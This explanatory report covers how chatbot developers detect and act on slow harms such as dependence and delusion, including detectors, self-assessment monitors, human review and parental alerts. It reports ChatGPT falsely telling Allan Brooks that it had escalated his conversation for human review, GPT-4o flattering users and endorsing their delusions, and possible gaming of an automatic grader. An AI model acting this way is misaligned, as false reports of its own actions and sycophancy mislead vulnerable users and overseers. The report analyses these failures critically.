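| Encouraging privacy violations | Helping the user to track someone secretly | Giving advice on the user's own accounts |

The detector uses only the chatbot's replies. This reduces how much sensitive user material people have to label, and the replies are the part of a conversation that developers can change most directly.

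The choice of which behaviours to detect is partly a value judgement, and the researchers keep it separate from the detector's accuracy. A detector could identify all eight behaviours perfectly even if they were the wrong ones to monitor.

### How the detector works

Few real conversations are labelled for these behaviours, so the researchers generated their own conversations. For each behaviour, GPT-5.4 wrote 700 single messages and 300 longer scenarios designed to elicit it. In the scenarios, it played the user for up to six turns, adapting to the chatbot's replies. Models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google produced 47,062 usable responses.

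GPT-5.4 then checked each response three times for each of the eight behaviours, and the majority answer became the label. GPT-5.4 did not reliably give a judgment on privacy violations, so for that behaviour it swapped roles with the DeepSeek model. All three answers agreed for 86.8% of the 373,873 labels. 2.7% of the labels were positive, so at most about one response in five showed the behaviour that its prompt was meant to elicit.

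The best version of the detector is a cascade, in which a cheap first stage decides what an expensive second stage will examine:

1. Software converts the reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. For each behaviour, a simple statistical classifier trained on the labels turns those numbers into a probability. The researchers set the cutoffs low enough to catch at least 90% of the real cases in their development data.
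2. An LLM judge examines only the behaviours that pass the cutoff, again by a majority of three answers. The cascade flags a behaviour only if the judge agrees with the classifier.

The classifier eliminates most calls to the judge. Sending the judge all 10,066 replies in a sample from WildChat would take 10,066 × 8 × 3 calls, or about 242,000. The classifier reduced this by 97.1%, to roughly 7,000. The reduction was 73% on the researchers' own test data, where the behaviours were much more common.

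### How accurate the flags are

One person labelled 644 of the synthetic responses by hand, and the researchers kept about 30% of these for the final test. Averaged over the eight behaviours, the results were:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Reduction in judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.76 | 0.74 | 100% |
| LLM judge alone | 0.80 | 0.78 | None |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 73% |

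The cascade raised fewer false alarms than the judge alone and missed only slightly more cases. But the test covered only around 190 responses, with few positive examples of some behaviours, so the cascade's advantage in precision is uncertain. Its lower cost is a stronger reason to use it.

Every version was weakest on claimed emotions, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) between 0.53 and 0.58. If precision and recall were both 0.55, nearly half of the flags would be wrong and the detector would miss nearly half of the real cases. People may disagree about which sentences between "I'm happy to help" and "I miss you" claim an emotion. Because only one person labelled the responses, the results can't show whether the detector misclassified these sentences or a second person would have labelled them as the detector did.

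The test responses also came from prompts designed to elicit the behaviours. The behaviours are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of flags would probably be false. When the researchers checked flags by hand in a small public set of replies from the logs of people who became deluded, 96.6% of the cascade's flags were correct. In Replika excerpts that users had posted on Reddit, about 76% were correct, compared with 38% for the classifier alone. The researchers reviewed only flagged replies, so neither check shows how many cases the cascade missed.

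The Replika excerpts also showed that the synthetic training data lacked role-play. The judge alone found claims of a physical body in 26.7% of the Replika replies, far more than the trained classifiers did. Of the replies it flagged, 77.1% contained actions written between asterisks, a role-play convention. A chatbot that takes the user's hand in a shared story probably isn't claiming to have a hand, although a user who is attached to it may not distinguish the story from such a claim. Because this language is common on companion chatbots, their developers would have to decide whether to count it as a claim of a body before they could use the flag rates.

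The published WildChat results contain an unexplained inconsistency. The cascade flagged 1.5% of replies, while the judge alone flagged 0.4%. Since the cascade flags a behaviour only when the judge also flags it, its rate should be no higher than the judge's, apart from small random differences between runs. At least one of the figures is probably wrong, but the reduction in judge calls doesn't depend on either.

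### Clusters of flags in delusional conversations

A single flag is weak evidence, so Akpinar and colleagues also looked at how flags accumulate. They ran the cascade on 6,237 chatbot replies from DelusionEval, and it flagged at least one behaviour in 14.9% of them.

The flags were clustered. When a reply showed one of the behaviours, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to show the same one. The ratio was lowest for claimed emotions and highest for reinforcing attachment. For example, if 2% of all replies reinforced attachment, about 15% of the replies right after one that did would too. Different behaviours also appeared together in one reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as they would by chance. The researchers left out privacy violations, which were too rare to analyse.

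This pattern could reflect escalation, but it could also come from differences between conversations. Suppose a chatbot claims emotions in 40% of its replies in one conversation out of ten, and never in the other nine. The overall rate is 4%, but a reply that follows such a claim has a 40% chance of containing another. The ratio is therefore 10, even though no reply has influenced the next. Mehta and colleagues' analysis of the same people's logs suggests that a chatbot's messages do influence its later ones, so some of the clustering may be real persistence, though the ratios don't measure how much.

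In either case, clusters can help a developer find the conversations that most need attention, but they don't show that the users are coming to harm. DelusionEval also has no comparison group of users who stayed well. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established which patterns of flags predict harm, and they warn against using flags to judge particular users.

A developer could test whether the eight behaviours contribute to loneliness and dependence by giving a random half of a group of volunteers a version of the chatbot trained to avoid them. If the trial were large enough and that half were no less lonely or dependent than the other half after several months, the developer would have good reason to monitor something else.

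### What the chatbot's replies leave out

The researchers required that each behaviour be recognisable in one reply, which excluded some of the most important risks. None of the eight behaviours covers ordinary flattery or agreement with a delusion. The detector would flag a chatbot that promised always to agree, but not one that agreed every day without promising to. Flattery like that of the April 2025 GPT-4o update would not set it off by itself, and neither would endless reassurance for a user with OCD.

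The detector also doesn't analyze users' messages, where dependence is often easiest to see. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) defined 14 signs of emotional overreliance in users' messages. They looked for these signs in 114 Character.AI and Replika chats donated by 110 adults, excluding pure role-play. They coded harm separately, and only when the harm's link to the chatbot appeared in the chat itself.

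At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the chats and harm in 10.5%, so a monitor that counted every sign as harm would have greatly overstated how common harm was. The most widespread sign was treating the chatbot as a real companion, which many people do without ill effects. Five chats accounted for about 61% of the messages that contained a sign.

Language models detected 12 of the 14 signs satisfactorily by Nguyen and colleagues' criteria. That result somewhat overstates the models' performance because, for each sign, the researchers report the best of many combinations of model and prompt, chosen on the same data they used for the score. The test sets also contained one real case for every four others, a much higher proportion than in ordinary chats.

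No combination detected users who wrote that they didn't need to talk to other people, or users who kept returning compulsively. The first sign appeared only five times and the second only once, so the failure proves little. But both are among the clearest signs that a chatbot is displacing the rest of someone's life, and a monitor for slow harm would need to catch them. The times at which a user opens the app may be better evidence of compulsive return than anything the user writes.

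### Claude's ratings of its own conversations

Anthropic has been running a different kind of monitor, called self-assessment, on real traffic since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, the priority for human review, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

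Anthropic's other real-time monitors, described in *building safeguards for claude*, are separate Claude models that each look for a particular type of policy violation. A separate model has to process the whole conversation again to judge it. With self-assessment, Claude has already processed the conversation to write its reply, and the intermediate results are still in a temporary store called the KV cache, so it only has to read a short instruction and write a brief answer. The additional computation is less than 2%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

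In tests on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't show how much misuse both models missed. According to 凤凰网, Claude learned the task from a more capable Claude model and inherits its blind spots. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is some evidence of its practical value.

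### Adapting self-assessment to slow harm

Anthropic built self-assessment to detect misuse, where the problem is usually what the user asks for. A user who is becoming dependent may never ask for anything harmful, so Anthropic would first have to change the assessment question to detect dependence. The new question could draw on the instructions Sharma and colleagues gave their judge. They told it to treat distress when the AI is unavailable and the loss of human support as evidence of dependence, but not long conversations, frequent use or sharing vulnerable material by themselves.

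Claude might need little retraining to answer new questions. 凤凰网 reports that Claude still caught more than 80% of fraud cases after researchers removed fraud from its training examples. But fraud is often apparent from a single request, while dependence usually isn't.

Claude would also have to judge its own conduct more than it does now. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that the rater is not independent of the model that wrote the reply. This matters more for interaction harms, which the chatbot's replies may cause. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots grade their own conversations leniently. Anthropic could use a different model as the rater, but that model would have to process each conversation from the beginning, which would eliminate most of the saving in computation.

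Another obstacle is that each rating covers one conversation. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups misuse flags by account every night, which helps it find accounts with many serious flags in a day. Someone whose reliance on Claude grows over six months may never have such a day. Anthropic also uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. This helps it detect harms visible only in aggregate, such as click farms, which generate fake online activity. The same technique could compare a person's conversations in March with those in September, but Anthropic would have to keep a sensitive record of that person for months.

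Even a complete record of someone's chats would leave out the rest of their life. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) proposes measuring the risk of dependency as

share of emotional episodes taken to the AI = episodes taken to the AI / all episodes in which the person tries to manage their emotions

averaged over time. Someone who takes five worries a week to Claude and fifteen to friends has a share of 0.25. Someone who takes the same five to Claude and has nobody else has a share of 1. Claude's logs contain five conversations in both cases, so Anthropic could learn the difference only if the user mentioned it or if somebody asked.

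Anthropic would therefore need a different way to measure accuracy. A stronger classifier can be a reasonable reference for misuse because its input includes the request. But it has no more information than Claude about what happens to the user afterwards, so Anthropic would have to check the ratings against later information from users.

### Whether monitors watch for the wrong harms

Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, object that developers' tests, filters and monitoring all concentrate on acute harms, especially suicide and self-harm. They say this is because those harms are visible and create legal risk for the companies. A filter for dangerous messages will not detect a chatbot that gradually weakens a user's sense of agency, displaces human relationships, or reinforces the habit of avoiding difficult things.

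Reported incidents suggest that this gap exists in practice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 54 of 695 incidents as unhealthy dependency, which forms through repeated use. In 49 of these, the system had relatively little autonomy, and people mostly came to rely on it as a confidant or adviser in place of others they might have turned to.

The objection is somewhat too sweeping, since OpenAI tracks emotional reliance and Microsoft's detector covers several behaviours that could foster it. There are also good reasons to put acute harms first. Someone who writes about suicide may be in danger that night, and a reviewer can recognise the message. The evidence on slower effects is much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research on AI's psychological effects as limited by small samples and a lack of long-term studies. A company that began monitoring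 for loss of agency now would check many healthy people against unvalidated thresholds. However, the thresholds will never improve if companies wait for better evidence before they collect any.

Williams, Zannone and Mateen propose clinical supervision as a model for oversight. Someone outside the treatment regularly reviews a therapist's work, looks for gradual changes in how the therapist practises, and can escalate serious cases. Even very capable therapists need this, because skill can't replace an outside view. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to track how interactions change across sessions, look for growing dependence or eroding boundaries, and have clear procedures for reporting and acting on harms, including subtle ones.

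This approach fits interaction harms better than message filters do, because it examines a relationship over time. But the comparison with therapy is limited, because a therapist and client normally agree on what the treatment is for, which lets a supervisor ask whether the client is making progress. Most chatbot users have not agreed on a goal and may not want anyone to follow their progress. A developer that supervises its own chatbot also profits from continued use, so it is not an outside observer.

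Human supervisors also could not follow hundreds of millions of users, so software would have to do most of the supervising, and it would make the same kinds of errors as the detectors above. Supervising the model instead of each relationship might be more practical. Independent clinicians could regularly read several months of conversations from volunteers and recommend changes to the chatbot. Williams, Zannone and Mateen leave the choice of measurements to developers and illustrate their proposal with a fictional therapy product, so there is no evidence yet that such supervision would detect slow harm any earlier.

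## From detection to action in ChatGPT

A detector helps a user only if the developer acts on its results. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. The delusion lasted about three weeks. The conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, or about 14 hours a day (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

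Brooks broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He later let Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, study the whole transcript.

### The flags in the Brooks conversation

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety classifiers repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Adler worked from the finished transcript, however, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the classifiers also ran on live conversations that May. Adler told Nolan that the classifiers could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". That could mean OpenAI recorded the flags and did nothing, or that it never ran the classifiers on his chats.

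The second reading fits better with Hill and Valentino-DeVries's finding that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress. Still, the company could have been running the classifiers for research without using them to find users in trouble.

Flags on one disastrous transcript also don't show that the classifiers would have distinguished Brooks from other users. GPT-4o was still sycophantic after the April rollback, and if it over-validated millions of people, the same classifiers would have flagged millions of harmless conversations.

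When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". Some hours later, it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". ChatGPT could not in fact send a conversation to a reviewer, and it had no information about whether any automatic system had flagged one. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, still found the claims convincing enough to ask the company, which confirmed that they were false.

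Someone who believes such a claim may see no need to report the problem elsewhere. Brooks was sceptical and wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering his transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. The next was a general message about chatbot errors that suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote again with more detail and still saw no sign that anyone had read his message.

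Adler accepts that OpenAI receives an enormous number of messages and that many of its support staff aren't equipped to help people in crisis. But a report like this one is much stronger evidence than a classifier's flag, because the user has already said he was harmed. Searching the support inbox for such reports would also have been far easier than searching every conversation. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

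### OpenAI's estimates and what it changed

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of its users might be in trouble. The last column below shows those rates applied to one billion weekly users. ChatGPT had passed that total by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users, out of one billion |
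|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. The message figure for suicide covers more than the user figure, since it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

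OpenAI warns that these estimates could change materially. Even if no user had psychosis or mania, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would produce the estimated share of messages showing signs of either. OpenAI did not publish its classifiers' error rates alongside the estimates. The estimates also do not show how many people were already unwell before they used ChatGPT.

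The company made several changes along with the estimates. More than 170 clinicians helped it improve the default model, for example by writing ideal replies to difficult messages and rating different models' responses. OpenAI also made ChatGPT refer more people to crisis lines, and it added the break reminders that had lapsed after the MIT study. If a sensitive conversation starts with another model, a router now moves it to a safer one, in real time according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

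None of these measures requires a person to read the chat, so they are cheap to apply to hundreds of millions of people. But the router still has to identify which conversations are sensitive, and much of Brooks's conversation was about mathematics and computer security, which might have looked like technical work. The break reminder depends only on elapsed time. At 14 hours a day, Brooks would have seen it often, but we can only guess whether he would have taken any notice.

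### Who measured the 65 to 80% improvement

OpenAI estimated from recent real traffic that the updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards than the GPT-5 model of August 2025. It also ran an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 replies.

| | Fall in poor replies in real traffic | Poor replies in the automated test, August to October | Fall in poor replies according to clinicians |
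|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% to 8% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% to 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 50% to 3% | 42% |

The clinicians found a much smaller improvement than OpenAI did, possibly in part because they compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August GPT-5. If GPT-4o handled these conversations better than that GPT-5, there was less room for improvement.

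Disagreement among the clinicians could also account for much of the gap. Two of them reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose every reply is either good or bad, and each clinician misjudges 15% of them at random. Two clinicians would then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 74.5%

That is in the middle of OpenAI's range. Now suppose the true share of bad replies falls from 40% to 10%, a reduction of 75%. The clinicians would report

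- before: 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 43%
- after: 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22%

which is a reduction of only 49%. So the clinicians' figures are compatible with a fall as large as the one OpenAI claims. They are also compatible with a smaller fall and a lenient automatic grader. OpenAI trained the model on the same written standards that its grader applies, so the model may have learned to satisfy those standards in ways that a clinician would not find helpful.

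An automatic score of 92% compliance is less precise than it sounds, because clinicians disagree about roughly a quarter of replies. Many of them would presumably dispute which replies belong in the 8% counted as failures.

Outside tests also suggest that the models improved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT lab that had worked on the earlier study found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. In DelusionEval, a later model, GPT-5.4, endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o. The estimate of how much the model improved in ordinary use still comes from OpenAI itself.

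OpenAI gave no starting rate for real traffic, so the percentage fall also doesn't show how many poor replies remain. If 10% of replies to people with signs of suicidal planning had been poor, a 65% fall would leave 3.5%. With 1.5 million such people each receiving one reply a week, that would be 52,500 poor replies a week. A starting rate of 1% would leave 5,250.

OpenAI had previously acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it tested these too. It reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations about suicide and self-harm that were chosen because they were likely to go wrong. It gave no equivalent figure for long conversations involving delusions, the kind Brooks had.

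### Notes that carry over between conversations

The October changes mostly concerned what ChatGPT does within one conversation. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation to another. For example, a user might describe despair on Monday and on Thursday ask a question that seems ordinary on its own but is worrying given Monday's conversation.

A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about the first conversation. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time and gives it to ChatGPT only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can then calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note, how much of the past it should cover and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

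OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply in difficult invented conversations:

| Improvement in safe replies | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The first row reflects better training on long conversations, so only the second is relevant to the notes. OpenAI again gave no starting rates. If 39% is a relative improvement, the share of safe replies could have risen from 40% to about 56%, leaving nearly half unsafe, or from 70% to about 97%.

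The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score could mean that nearly every note contained a trivial slip or, if the scale runs from 1 to 5, that about one note in six got the lowest mark and the rest were perfect. A seriously mistaken note would be worse than a mistaken reply, because it could make ChatGPT treat someone as dangerous or suicidal in later conversations without that person knowing why.

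OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. User preference is a reasonable test here because the concern is that extra caution might make everyday conversations worse, though it was a poor test of safety in April 2025.

Safety summaries show that a developer can connect a user's conversations without letting staff read them all, which is relevant to the privacy objection to studying slow harm. However, OpenAI uses them only for self-harm and harm to others, and it mentions biology and cybersecurity as the next areas. A note that a user had stopped seeing friends would be technically similar, but such notes would cover many more people, most of them in no immediate danger, and OpenAI would have to keep them for months for them to be useful.

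### When a person reads the conversation

Some cases go to human reviewers. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that examines conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others and can ban their accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains the process in more detail:

1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.
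3. In the few cases that suggest serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk using structured criteria.
4. If the risk to others is credible and imminent, OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI has people review conversations because automated systems can miss what a user intends, but reading messages in context takes time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group sifting through millions of messages cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

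A backlog could form quickly if OpenAI wanted a person to check everyone with signs of suicidal planning. At one billion users, that would be 1.5 million people a week. If half the flags were false, reviewers would have 3 million conversations to read. At five minutes each, that is 250,000 hours of work a week, enough to occupy more than 7,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI therefore has to use software to choose which cases people review, and a real case ranked too low may not be reviewed in time.

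Review is also intrusive. One person in the Pulitzer Center story, Sarah, felt that she read people's diaries for a living. Drawing on leaked documents and real prompts, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI also has people read users' prompts to improve its models, and that some of those chats contain sensitive personal information. Users who learn of this may confide less, which would leave any safety monitor with less to detect.

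OpenAI's plans suggest that people will review fewer conversations. *Fighting NYT user privacy invasion* promises encryption that would stop even OpenAI from reading private conversations. Automated systems would look for safety problems and could escalate only serious misuse and critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers. A user's growing dependence on the chatbot would probably never qualify, so the automated systems would have to handle it without human review.

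### The decision not to call the police

OpenAI designed most of this process to handle users who might attack other people. That problem differs from interaction harm, but it has produced the best-documented case of OpenAI staff disagreeing about whether to act on a flag.

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relies on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a discussion among about a dozen employees. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

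In February 2026, Canadian police alleged that Van Rootselaar, 18, had killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and injured about 25 before dying by suicide (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). By September, plaintiffs had filed 37 lawsuits in California, alleging that ChatGPT helped plan the attack and that OpenAI failed to act on the warnings (OECD, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting*, 2026).

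Unlike in the Brooks case, the detector worked and people read the result. The disagreement was over how much risk justifies calling the police. At the time, reviewers could involve the police when there was an immediate risk of serious physical harm, and a user who describes violent scenarios without naming a place or date may not seem to meet that test. Banning the account also left OpenAI unable to see what the user wrote there.

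Two months after the shooting, OpenAI published the process described above. OpenAI still requires a credible and imminent risk but now describes the criteria as flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to ChatGPT. OpenAI did not name Tumbler Ridge in that statement, but the wording seems to address a case like it.

It's hard to judge the original decision fairly from its outcome without knowing how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025 and what became of their owners. If there were three such accounts, OpenAI should have called the police about all of them, but if there were 10,000, doing so would have sent officers to thousands of people who were never going to hurt anyone.

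Such visits can be dangerous, particularly for people in a mental health crisis. Nolan describes the case of Alex Taylor, who came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. In April 2025 Taylor's father called the police after an altercation, hoping they would take his son for a psychiatric evaluation. Officers shot and killed Taylor. A reviewer at OpenAI would have less information than Taylor's father, who knew his son and had good reason to call, because the reviewer would see only what a stranger had typed.

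### Alerts to parents and friends

Notifying someone close to the user is a milder step than calling the police. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. They can't read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar feature for adults, who can choose a friend, relative or carer for OpenAI to notify. This is less intrusive because the user opts in beforehand. But someone who has replaced other people with a chatbot may have nobody to choose.

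On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and added notifications about eating disorders. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US child-safety group Common Sense Media, had tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts, sending more than 4,000 in total.

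The testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parent accounts and used them to explicitly discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert about these conversations, and alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that warranted it. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but the institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it.

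Thirteen accounts is a small sample, but it is enough to rule out a reliable alert. If alerts reached parents in even a quarter of such cases, the chance that no parent would receive one across 13 independent accounts would be about 2%.

The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history rather than the severity of what a teenager says. Chance is another possible explanation. If each worrying conversation had a 5% chance of triggering an alert, an account with three such conversations would have a 14% chance of at least one alert, and an account with 40 would have an 87% chance. Old accounts would therefore usually trigger an alert and new ones usually wouldn't, even if the system ignored history. OpenAI would need to fix these two faults differently, but in both cases a parent could receive no alert on the first night.

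The method has weaknesses. The testers were adults acting as teenagers, and a new account that immediately raises suicide may not resemble a real one. OpenAI's reviewers consider a user's behaviour over time and might reasonably have doubted such an account, but that would be a poor reason to stay silent, because a real teenager in crisis can also open a new account. The comparison before and after the launch is weaker still, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month, and a change in the underlying model could explain some of the differences that the institute attributes to the new mode. The institute also takes money from some of the companies whose products it evaluates, although it says it has full editorial independence.

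The alerts have gaps that better crisis detection wouldn't close. OpenAI tries to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, but accounts that the testers had registered as adults never switched to the teen version, even after the testers told ChatGPT they were 13. Parents also have to link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts. If one teenager in four had a linked parent and OpenAI detected 80% of crises among those teenagers, parents would learn of only one teenage crisis in five.

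### How sure OpenAI should be before it acts

If OpenAI fails to alert the parents of a teenager in real danger, the teenager could die. OpenAI could alert more parents by lowering the threshold, but it would then send more false alarms. After a false alarm, a hostile parent might demand to know what the conversation was about and learn that the teenager is gay or wants to leave home. The teenager might also never mention distress to a chatbot again.

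The right threshold depends on the action. Let p be the probability that a flagged case is real, M the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and C the harm that acting would cause if it isn't. Acting is better on average when

pM > (1 − p)C

p > C / (C + M)

If a parental alert would prevent 20 times as much harm in a real case as it would cause in a false one, OpenAI should send it whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. At that threshold, about 19 out of 20 alerts could be false. Parents would find that hard to accept and might start to ignore the alerts, which would lower M.

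A break reminder takes a healthy user a few seconds, so even a very unreliable detector can justify one. The same goes for moving a conversation to a safer model, provided that model is nearly as useful. For a call to the police, the harm of a false alarm (C) is large, but so is the harm of a mass shooting. If one in 2,000 users with similar chats would go on to attack someone, calling the police about all of them would be justified only if each call in a real case prevented about 2,000 times as much harm as a needless visit causes. People could reasonably disagree about whether it would, and it depends on what the police could do eight months before an attack.

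M is the harm that the action would prevent, which may be much less than the harm that would occur without it. A referral to a crisis line prevents nothing if the user ignores it. OpenAI has published figures on how its models reply and how its notes score, but these don't show how often a referral, an alert or a reminder led to help. OpenAI could ask parents who receive an alert whether it was justified and what they did next. Their answers would give it estimates of both p and M.

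For slow harms, the formula favours mild measures taken early. OpenAI could have suggested that Brooks stop for the night without being sure he was deluded. It could have seen from timestamps that he was using ChatGPT 14 hours a day, without a classifier or reviewer reading anything he wrote. Some programmers and people who leave a chat window open would have received the same suggestion, but it would barely have inconvenienced them.

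## Withdrawing a model or feature that people rely on

An unnecessary suggestion to stop for the night does a user almost no harm, but taking away a chatbot that someone confides in every day can do a lot. Developers have nevertheless withdrawn conversations, features and whole models, often for reasons that had little to do with dependence.

### Ending a single conversation

Since August 2025, some Claude models have been able to end conversations in Anthropic's consumer apps. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the feature is mainly meant to protect Claude, not the user. Anthropic doesn't know whether Claude has any moral status, but wants to take simple precautions in case it does. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed apparent distress when users sought harmful content and tended to end such conversations when it could.

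Claude may end a conversation only after several attempts to redirect it have failed, or when the user asks Claude to end it. The user can then start a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that Claude kept chatting when a reporter tried to provoke it.

These rules would not have covered someone like Allan Brooks, who was neither abusive nor asking for anything forbidden. Anthropic also tells Claude not to end a conversation if the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. That is sensible, since the person may not be talking to anyone else at that moment.

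There is still a case for closing a conversation that has become delusional, because Mehta and colleagues' analysis suggests that the chatbot's earlier messages help sustain the delusions. A new conversation starts without those messages, unless a memory feature carries them over. The chatbot could suggest continuing in a new chat without dismissing the user.

ChatGPT's break reminders aim to protect users, but users can ignore them. A daily time limit is the closest thing to an enforced pause. The companion chatbot company Character.AI imposed one on teenagers in the weeks before it closed its main feature to them.

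### Closing open-ended chat to teenagers

Character.AI lets people create characters and talk to them. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, as Fortune (2025) reported. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company would gradually lower. It promised them other ways to use the characters, such as making videos and stories.

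In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said that news reports and regulators had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This is a concern about interaction harm. A company that accepted this concern could not solve the problem with a better filter, because the problem might be teenagers' relationship with the chatbot.

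Outside pressure was also strong. Fortune (2026) describes mounting lawsuits and a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots' effects on young people. In January 2026 Character.AI settled five lawsuits alleging that its chatbot had contributed to teenagers' suicides, according to Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026). Character.AI's leadership did not seem fully convinced of the danger. Futurism quoted Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, as telling Wired that a character is "very rarely" a true replacement for a human.

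To enforce the closure, Character.AI combined its own age-estimation model with outside tools such as the identity service Persona (Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*). SiliconANGLE put the number affected at about 10% of 20 million users. Suppose the age model recognised 90% of those 2 million teenagers and mistook 5% of the 18 million adults for minors. It would miss 200,000 teenagers and shut out 900,000 adults until they proved their age. The company would probably accept missing teenagers more readily than it should, because shutting out adults produces complaints.

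The closure also left other features open. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges in a legal complaint that minors could still use Stories, a new feature, to set up explicit and romantic scenarios between characters. If that is true, it is a failure of content control. It doesn't by itself undermine the company's reason for the closure, because a teenager who directs a scene between two characters isn't necessarily in a continuing relationship with either.

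Meetali Jain, a lawyer who has represented families suing the company, objected more broadly in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that an age limit doesn't change the incentives behind the design, and that adults are susceptible too. An age limit is a crude proxy for vulnerability, because it takes the feature away from many teenagers who were fine and doesn't protect vulnerable adults.

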